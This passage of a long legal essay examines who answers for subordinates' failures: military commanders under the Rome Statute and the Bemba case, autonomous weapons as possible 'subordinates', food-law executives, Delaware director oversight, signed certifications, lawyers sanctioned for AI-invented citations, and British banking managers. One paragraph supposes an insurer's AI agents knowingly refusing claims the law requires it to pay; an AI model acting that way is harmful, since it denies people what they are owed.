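| "Should have known" (Rome Statute) | Met | Met, if a competent commander would have set one up |

The Čelebići rule gives the colonel a reason to discourage reports, much as strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for bribery. The Rome Statute removes that reason, and company law has moved in a similar direction with directors. But the Statute also means a commander can become a war criminal through negligence, even though the soldier who committed the crime usually had to intend it. Many lawyers find that hard to justify, especially since the commander is convicted of involvement in murder or even genocide.

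One way to reduce the difficulty is to treat the commander's failure as a separate wrong. In *Halilović* (2005), the Yugoslavia tribunal said that a commander is responsible for his own omission, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes, and not as though he had committed them himself. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, and most scholars and judges read it that way.

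### Bemba and the remote commander

In March 2016, Jean-Pierre Bemba became the first person the International Criminal Court convicted under Article 28. He had led a rebel army in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 troops across the border to help the president of the Central African Republic resist a coup. They murdered, raped and robbed civilians until they withdrew the following March. Bemba mostly stayed in the Congo, but he could reach his officers by radio and satellite phone.

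The trial judges found that he had effective control because he could, among other things, issue orders, discipline his troops, supply their weapons and bring them home. They also found that he knew about the crimes, so they did not have to decide what "should have known" meant. He had responded by setting up inquiries, warning the troops in a speech, and putting seven soldiers on trial for minor looting. The judges thought these measures grossly inadequate and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

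In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country, and had overlooked a letter in which, by Bemba's account, he asked the Central African authorities for an international investigation. The majority also said that a court could not list everything a commander might have done and convict him for leaving something out. Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the ruling as requiring that the shortcomings in his measures be serious, and that he know about them and be able to correct them.

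Bemba therefore still had a duty despite his distance from the troops, but the judges expected him to do less to fulfil it. That is reasonable for tasks such as interviewing witnesses abroad, which depended on another government's help. It is less convincing for bringing the troops home, which he could order from anywhere, and he had chosen to be remote when he sent them across a border. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. Yamashita was hanged although an enemy army had cut him off from many of his troops. Bemba had far better communications, yet he received far more allowance for distance.

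### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Not all such weapons use AI. A naval mine, for example, explodes when a ship passes, whoever is aboard.

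The captain's rule extends to machines fairly easily. Pyle imagines a captain who leaves an automated system steering the ship and goes to bed. The system misidentifies another vessel and does not alert her, and several of her crew die. Pyle argues that the captain must answer for the deaths, just as Benson did, because she decided to rely on the system and kept the duty to oversee it. Pyle adds that software is more predictable than a tired officer. That may be true of an autopilot but is doubtful for a system that learns, and Pyle concedes that learning can produce outcomes nobody could reasonably foresee. Her conclusion doesn't depend on software being predictable, though, because the Navy can remove a captain without asking what the officer of the deck was thinking, and so can do the same if a machine with no thoughts was in that role.

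Criminal law is harder to extend to AI systems, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can count as a subordinate because it operates within a system of command, as a soldier does, and a commander can give it orders, limit its targets, monitor it and withdraw it. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Criminal Court treated similar powers as signs of effective control.

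They accept that control can fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, ran on a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not contact it once it was there. A weapon may also act in nanoseconds, or send back more data than anyone can read. But they argue that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon he could neither control nor reliably predict. A court could find that a commander who did so, or who ignored news of a defect or an available software update, should have known what would happen.

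A weapon cannot intend a crime in the ordinary sense, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander must also stop a mentally ill soldier who is killing civilians, even though a court might excuse the soldier. On this view, the unlawful killing triggers the commander's duty, whether or not the killer is guilty. They also suggest that a weapon could meet the legal definition of knowledge by registering the consequences of its actions, but their argument does not depend on this more doubtful claim.

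Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. Commanders can aim, limit and withdraw every weapon they have, but that control does not make a rifle a subordinate. They control people through training, orders, promotion and discipline, which assume that people have some common sense and fear punishment. Commanders also have a duty to punish or report the guilty, and there is nobody to punish if a machine did the act. Spadaro accepts that a superior may be liable when a soldier has an excuse such as mental illness, but considers this too exceptional to support a rule for machines, which can never have a guilty mind.

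Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a town without looking at its test results, and it attacks a clinic because the ambulances outside resemble army trucks. Neither he nor the operator wanted or expected this. Buchan and Tsagourias could hold him liable if he had effective control, because he should have checked the test results. On Spadaro's reading, the commander is not liable as a superior, because no human subordinate has committed a crime.

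If the same weapon goes back into use unchanged, the two sides disagree less. Spadaro says that the first malfunction puts everyone on notice, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until someone has fixed it. If an operator now uses it with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, the commander is responsible for failing to prevent that crime. That intent or knowledge may still be difficult to prove. The International Criminal Court generally requires virtual certainty about the result, and an operator who knows that one attack in ten goes wrong is far from certain about the next one.

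Spadaro reads the current law more accurately, since the treaties describe commanders and the people under them. But on her reading, nobody is criminally responsible for the first clinic unless the commander's carelessness breaks some other law. Spadaro would close this gap by keeping a human in enough control of the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does. Another option is to punish the careless deployment itself, which wouldn't require treating the weapon as a subordinate. American military law already has an offence of dereliction of duty, and Pyle argues that a captain who launches a system without understanding its likely effects could be guilty of it.

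The newest proposals go further than Buchan and Tsagourias. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI as a "digital subordinate" even when it only recommends targets and humans approve the strikes. The humans behind the system would face discipline, and developers and procurement officers could count as commanders. This greatly broadens the concept of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude developers and manufacturers because influence over a weapon's behaviour, however strong, is not command over its use.

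The new doctrine also seems unnecessary for one of Scharf and Bazzy's examples. In late 2023 the Israeli army used an AI tool to estimate the location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike on him despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and the strike killed more than 125 civilians. Whether or not the strike was lawful, people had warned the officers about its effects, so a court could directly judge their decision to approve it.

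However, human approval can mean very little. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target, and about one in ten of its identifications was reportedly wrong. Punishing operators for those errors would do little to change the number of targets, which their superiors control.

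### What governments agreed in Geneva

In 2019 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for using the weapons, which should operate within a responsible chain of command. Another principle is that the weapons should not be treated as if they were human, which is in tension with calling them subordinates.

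Governments disagree about how much control humans must have over weapons. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding requirement, such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The United States rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that the law of war already requires human judgement, that no single threshold suits both a ship's defences against drones and an attack in a city, and that commanders and operators will stay accountable anyway.

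The American position relies largely on accountability rather than a fixed rule. That is risky while lawyers disagree about whether a commander is criminally liable for an unexpected attack. A flexible standard also makes it harder for a court to find that a commander fell short. But a rule requiring human control would not solve the problem by itself, since an operator with twenty seconds per target might technically satisfy it.

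The expert group finished its report in September, and the treaty's members met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on new rules. About 100 states wanted those rules to be binding, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ran until after four in the morning on 21 November.

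The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The new mandate still goes further than the group's previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, so it may do little to settle which commander a court could punish.

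Some observers and former officials want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated outside it in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

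## Company directors and officers: reporting systems and signed statements

Under American food and drug law, a company president can be convicted of a crime because of contaminated stock he knew nothing about. The Rome Statute is less strict with military commanders, since it requires at least that they should have known about the crimes. Shareholders who sue directors over a disaster must prove bad faith, which is much harder than what food prosecutors have to prove. Other rules require executives, auditors and lawyers to sign for work that other people did.

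### The president and the rats

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not reach a verdict on the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter admitted that this was hard on people who had not knowingly done wrong, but wrote that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on the public, which could not protect itself.

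Frankfurter refused to say which employees were closely enough involved in a shipment to be guilty, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, who dissented in Yamashita's case three years later, objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

The doctrine usually takes its name from the later case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings throughout the basement and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's legal vice-president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already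 dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at the food.

Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975 by six votes to three. Under its test, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A defendant who claims he was "powerless" to prevent the violation must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

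The defence should protect people with only nominal responsibility. It helped Park little, because he had the power to change the system even if he could not do the cleaning himself. The Court remarked that a president who could not control daily conditions in 874 shops might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of elementary violations. Visiting one site a week, Park could have seen every warehouse in four months, but would have needed nearly 17 years to see every shop. He could also have sent an inspector who did not report to the people in charge of sanitation.

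The first letter makes the conviction easier to accept. Apart from the divisional vice-president, the same people looked after sanitation in Philadelphia and Baltimore, so Park had been warned that his arrangements were failing. Convicting an executive who had received no warning would be harder to justify, but the Court's test does not clearly distinguish the two cases. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought that the majority had described a negligence standard, which he supported, but that the trial judge had not explained that standard to the jury. In his view, the judge had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

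### Three months in prison for contaminated eggs

A $250 fine is a token penalty for a wealthy executive, but this kind of misdemeanour can also lead to prison. In 2010, contaminated eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, gave an estimated 56,000 Americans salmonella. The owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to the same kind of misdemeanour that Park was convicted of. The judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

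Both DeCosters said they had not known the company was shipping contaminated eggs, and the prosecution accepted this. But they had known for years that tests of their hens and barns were coming back positive. Before July 2010 they tested the eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that had bought some. Inspectors later found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Employees had bribed a government inspector, and the sentencing judge found that the DeCosters knew about the bribe.

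An appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy wrote that this was not vicarious liability, because the two men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the contamination, not for what their employees did. She described that failure as negligent, so her opinion supports prison for careless executives better than for blameless ones. The full court refused to rehear the case.

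Prosecutors could therefore use the doctrine widely, but they seldom do. The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *Under U.S. v. Park*, calls the case "seldom used". The FDA once instructed staff in its manual to check whether an executive knew of the violation and took part in it before recommending prosecution, but according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, the agency removed that requirement. The consequences of a conviction can also be more severe than the sentence. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours of this kind in 2007. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, although an appeal court later told it to justify the length of the ban.

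Becker's evidence suggests that rare prosecutions with uncertain penalties are a weak deterrent. But an executive who reads about DeCoster can reduce the risk at modest cost by having the eggs tested. The doctrine seems most useful for dangers like this, where a known test exists and the person at the top can order it.

### Directors who never heard about the listeria

Directors are further from a company's work than its president is. Most meet a few times a year and have other jobs. Rulings by the Delaware Supreme Court matter because so many large American companies are incorporated in that state. In 1963 the court held that the directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers did not have to set up a system to look for price-fixing when they had no reason to suspect any.

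Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after employees made illegal payments to doctors. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that their company has a system for reporting lawbreaking to them. He also wrote that a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in company law to win.

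In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach and set out two ways directors can breach the duty. They can completely fail to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore its reports. In both cases, the directors must know that they are not doing their job. Carelessness, even gross negligence, is not enough. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do, but not for bad faith.

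Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board. The court therefore dismisses the case unless the shareholders can show that at least half the directors could not decide impartially, usually because those directors would probably be held liable.

For years very few claims got past that stage. One exception involved Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine described what the shareholders had pieced together from the company's records. Blue Bell received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the minutes of that year's board meetings did not mention listeria. The board had no committee on food safety,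 set aside no time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. When the directors finally discussed a recall in February 2015, they left the response to the managers.

The company had food-safety inspections and written procedures, and a lower court had considered these a sufficient system. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because neither the inspections nor the procedures brought information to the directors, and food safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, pleaded guilty in 2023 to a misdemeanour under the same law as Park and paid a $100,000 fine.

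### Boeing, twice

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed a shareholder claim against the directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a safety committee that would receive regular reports from management.

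In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Everyone survived. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, without recording the removal, and failed to put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed their claim in August 2026.

| Claim | What reached the board, as the judges described it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell's directors | No reports on the positive listeria tests | Went ahead in 2019; settled for $60 million |
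| Boeing's directors, after the crashes | No regular reports on aircraft safety | Went ahead in 2021; settled for $237.5 million |
| McDonald's directors | Reports of sexual harassment, which they took steps to address | Dismissed in 2023 |
| Boeing's directors, after the door plug | Safety reports at every meeting | Dismissed in 2026 |

The second Boeing board received a great deal of information in reports. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on the reports and argued that they contained dozens of warnings. Zurn, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), wrote that many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and that others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. A warning counts only if the need to act on it is so clear that ignoring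 it shows a conscious disregard of duty.

One set of reports was more closely related to the accident. Workers were wrongly stamping manufacturing steps as complete, and directors learned from a 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn thought the directors could leave the problem to managers, who were analysing its causes and retraining staff. Park's prosecutor had argued almost the opposite to the jury, saying that Park had a system too and it had failed three times. Under Delaware law, directors who respond to bad news with a plan aren't liable even if the plan doesn't work, but a food company president who does the same may be guilty of a crime.

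It makes sense to protect directors who ask for reports, because if every worrying report could support a lawsuit, boards would do better to receive fewer. Zurn said that the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Her ruling gives boards a reason to set up the reporting channels that Blue Bell lacked, but little reason to press managers once the reports arrive. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) nevertheless advises directors to review whether their reporting provides meaningful oversight.

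The same distinctions would apply to an insurer whose AI agents decide medical claims. If the directors hear that the agents make expensive mistakes, a court would treat this as a business risk and give them wide discretion over how to respond. But they could be liable if they learn that the agents are refusing claims the law requires the company to pay and knowingly let this continue. Directors who arranged to hear nothing about software that made most of the company's decisions would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

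### Officers who must report upwards

A reporting system depends on people below the board. David Fairhurst was head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. Shareholders alleged that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop and harassed employees himself. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. No Delaware court had expressly decided this before.

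Officers' duties are mostly limited to their own areas. They must try to set up a system for getting information about those areas, deal with signs of trouble and report them to superiors or the board. The head of human resources need not audit the accounts, but an officer who gets credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere cannot ignore it just because it concerns another department. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

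This fills a gap that the Blue Bell case exposed, since directors cannot respond to test results that managers withhold. It has not made the claims much easier to win. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because he decided that they had responded to the harassment. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the case against Fairhurst then failed too, because an impartial board could decide for itself whether to sue him.

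Trials are rarer still. Directors of Meta went to trial in July 2025 over the company's handling of Facebook users' data, but the parties settled on the second day for an amount later disclosed as $190 million. Such claims therefore put pressure on directors mainly through the threat of settlements. Insurers often pay these, which weakens the personal incentive, although a settlement can also bring reforms, as it did at Boeing.

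### Signing for the accounts

When Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002, their chief executives said they had not known the accounts were false. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report.

The signing officers certify that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls that bring them information, have evaluated those controls, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. The second group matters more for someone who cannot check the figures. A chief executive can honestly claim not to have known about a false invoice, but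 will find it harder to claim not to have known that he or she never tested the controls.

An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. Another part of the Act comes closer to strict liability. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can make the two officers return bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after the faulty accounts were first published. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the Commission never accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. In 2016 a federal appeal court confirmed that officers can be made to repay the money even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

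Few chief executives could check the accounts of a large company, so many asked the people below them to sign too. Typically, the finance managers of local offices certify their figures to a regional head, who certifies to the chief financial officer. Lawyers and sales managers may also sign, for instance to confirm that nobody has made a secret side agreement with a customer.

These lower certificates identify someone to question about each figure and give managers a chance to raise problems, but they are poor evidence that everything is right. If 50 managers sign and each certificate is independently 98% likely to be accurate, the chance that all 50 are accurate is 36% (0.98⁵⁰). Most of the errors will be too small to matter to investors, but nobody can tell from a clean set of signatures which ones do matter.

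The certificates also protect the chief executive. If the accounts turn out to be false, the chief executive can produce 50 clean certificates signed by managers as evidence of having been deceived. This shifts blame down to the managers, whereas a British accounting officer's written direction shifts it up to the minister. The chief executive may have been deceived, and a manager who lied deserves the blame, but a chief executive who wants to be deceived can collect the same signatures.

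### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy knew. One of them, Weston Smith, said he threatened to resign in August 2002 rather than certify the false accounts, but gave in and signed.

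Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, the company's home city, acquitted him of all 36 charges.

Although Scrushy had signed the statements, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, so jurors who distrusted the five witnesses had as much reason to acquit him of false certification as of ordinary fraud. Three months earlier, a New York jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, who made a similar denial, under older fraud laws that did not require a false certificate. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion for shareholders' losses.

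One acquittal is weak evidence about deterrence, and Smith's testimony is mixed. He tried to leave because he faced having to sign, as Congress would have hoped, but he then signed anyway.

### Whether certification changed the accounts

The first certificates came in the summer of 2002, when the Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. If investors had thought the oath revealed something, share prices should have moved when an executive signed or failed to sign. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such reaction. But Beverly Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that banks' shares rose, particularly at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. The two results may be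 compatible, because an oath adds little when investors can already see most of what they need.

Share prices measure what investors believed, not whether the accounts improved. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) looked for signs that managers were adjusting profits. Adjusting them through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their debts, had grown more common until 2002 and then declined. But managers increasingly raised reported profits by changing how they ran the business, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Officers can truthfully certify those profits even if the changes harm the company.

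Certification explains at most part of the decline in accounting adjustments. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required new tests of internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapse. Because all of this affected nearly every listed company at once, researchers had no good way to isolate the effect of the signature.

### Auditors who sign in their own names

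Britain made a narrower change. Auditors had signed company accounts in the name of their firm, but for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, the Companies Act 2006 required the partner in charge of the audit to sign in his or her own name as well. Under the Act, this adds nothing to the partner's civil liability. The partner was already responsible for a team of junior auditors, and the main change was that outsiders could see who the partner was.

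Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the signature requirement. Audit quality improved on several indirect measures. Abnormal accruals fell; these are the part of reported profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a company's sales and assets do not explain. Fewer companies just reached an earnings target, a result that can suggest someone adjusted the figures. Auditors gave qualified opinions more often, meaning that they objected to something in the accounts. Share prices followed reported earnings more closely, and audit fees rose.

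The rule's effect is hard to isolate because the rule was introduced during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li tried to allow for this by comparing British companies with foreign ones whose signature rules had not changed. That helps, but the crisis affected countries differently, and the rule applied to all British companies at once, so none could serve as a domestic comparison. The higher fees are also ambiguous, because partners may have done more work or may have charged for a greater risk to their reputations.

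Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay and colleagues, 2014) found no clear improvement when the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. American firms have had to name the partner in a public filing since 2017, but the partner need not sign. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that this improved audits. Signing may still work better than being named in a database few people read, but British data from one unusual period cannot establish that.

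### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Since 2023, judges have applied this rule to filings that cite cases invented by AI systems. The lawyer who signed was often not the one who had used the AI.

That was true of the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming judge fined the lawyer who had used AI $3,000. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, who had let their signatures go on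 the document without reading it.

The ruling in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) was much harsher. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner who had been stabbed by other inmates, sued the former head of Alabama's prisons. The law firm Butler Snow represented the defendant. One of its partners, Matthew Reeves, added unchecked citations from ChatGPT to two motions. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, signed and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name also appeared on the motions, did not check the citations either.

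Judge Anna Manasco removed all three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She ordered them to show her decision to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had not stopped other lawyers from doing the same thing. She did not penalize the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had paid outsiders to check its other filings after learning of the problem. The outcome for the firm resembles a successful defence of reasonable steps, and it left the supervisor worse off than his employer.

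Supervisors have less excuse for missing invented cases in a motion than for missing errors in almost any other arrangement. At five minutes per citation, a junior colleague can check a motion with 20 citations for invented cases in less than two hours, though confirming that the real cases support the argument takes longer. A captain cannot watch the bridge all night, and a chief executive cannot check a million invoices. The opposing side also has strong reason to check the citations, so the chance of detection is high and, on Becker's reasoning, even a modest penalty should deter.

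Yet the cases continued, and by the end of 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions involving such material, many of them about filings by people without lawyers. Lawyers who paste in false citations probably trust the system or assume that a colleague has checked them, rather than weighing the gain against the penalty. A heavier penalty will not change what they do unless it also makes them doubt the text. That is perhaps the best argument for Manasco's order that the three show her decision to so many other people.

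English judges have put more weight on the people who run the office. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures against the problem, and said that in future cases it would ask whether they had. American judges have continued to focus on the people who sign. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), a Kansas judge fined a group of patent lawyers a total of $12,000, including some who had signed a colleague's work without checking it.

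## Naming the responsible manager in advance: the British banking rules

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required British banks to tell regulators in advance which manager is responsible for each part of the business. Courts usually decide who was responsible after something has gone wrong, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Under the regime, if part of the business breaks the rules, regulators can fine or ban the manager named for it for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, even if the manager knew nothing about it.

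Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### Bankers who had not known

After the British government rescued several banks in 2008, many people expected regulators to punish the executives who had run them. At HBOS, one of the largest of these banks, the regulator at the time penalized only Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending. It fined him £500,000 and banned him in 2012, but took no such action against the chief executives he had reported to.

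A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported in June 2013 that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. If a committee had approved a disastrous policy, each member could say that the others had too.

Regulators already had to approve people for senior posts, but they found it hard to penalize managers for their subordinates' work. In 2012, a tribunal overturned a £100,000 fine against John Pottage, who ran the Swiss bank UBS's wealth management business in Britain. The regulator had argued that he should have ordered a full review of the business's controls sooner. The tribunal accepted that the controls had serious flaws, but held that the regulator had not proved his response unreasonable.

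### Posts, statements and a map

The new regime makes it easier to identify the person in charge. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a designated senior post, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what he or she answers for. The regulators also list certain responsibilities that the bank must assign to a named senior manager. The bank draws up a *responsibilities map* that shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. Every part of the business must have someone responsible for it.

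Suppose a bank overcharges customers who have fallen behind on their mortgages. Without a responsibilities map, the head of mortgages can say that operations was responsible for collecting arrears, and the head of operations can say that the mortgage department set the charges. The map requires the bank to choose which of them is responsible before anything goes wrong.

The "certification" in the regime's name applies to less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers. Every year the bank must certify that they are fit for their jobs. The bank is certifying people, whereas American executives certify their company's accounts and controls.

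The map settles who was in charge, but not whether that person did the job properly. To penalize a senior manager for a breach by the bank, the regulator must show that

- the bank broke a rule,
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Senior managers must also follow separate conduct rules, one of which requires them to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business complies. They may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. Ignorance is no defence if a competent manager would have found out, so the standard is closer to the Rome Statute's "should have known" than to the bad-faith test that Delaware courts apply to directors.

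### Who has to prove it

The 2013 law that created the regime originally went further. Once the regulator had proved a breach in a manager's area, the manager would have had to prove that he or she had taken reasonable steps. The manager usually knows best what those steps were and where to find the records.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a compliance officer warned the head of mortgages about the charges at a meeting where nobody took minutes. Under the reversed burden, the manager would lose if she could not show how she responded, whereas under the ordinary rule the regulator would lose if it could not show that her response was inadequate.

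The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversed burden, and Parliament replaced it the following year with the three-part test. The government was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and considered the original rule disproportionate for them. Banks had warned that good candidates would refuse senior posts and that managers would spend their time collecting evidence to defend themselves. Lawyers also expected a human rights challenge, because a heavy regulatory fine can count as a criminal penalty, and people facing a criminal penalty are presumed innocent.

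Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks. Defenders replied that it made little substantive difference because managers still had to take the same steps. They were right about managers' duties, but Pottage's case showed that a regulator can fail to prove its case even when the controls were plainly bad.

### A supplier's letter at TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. TSB decided to move to a new system, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate with subcontractors. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was accountable for the migration and responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He knew the supplier well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish arm before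 joining TSB.

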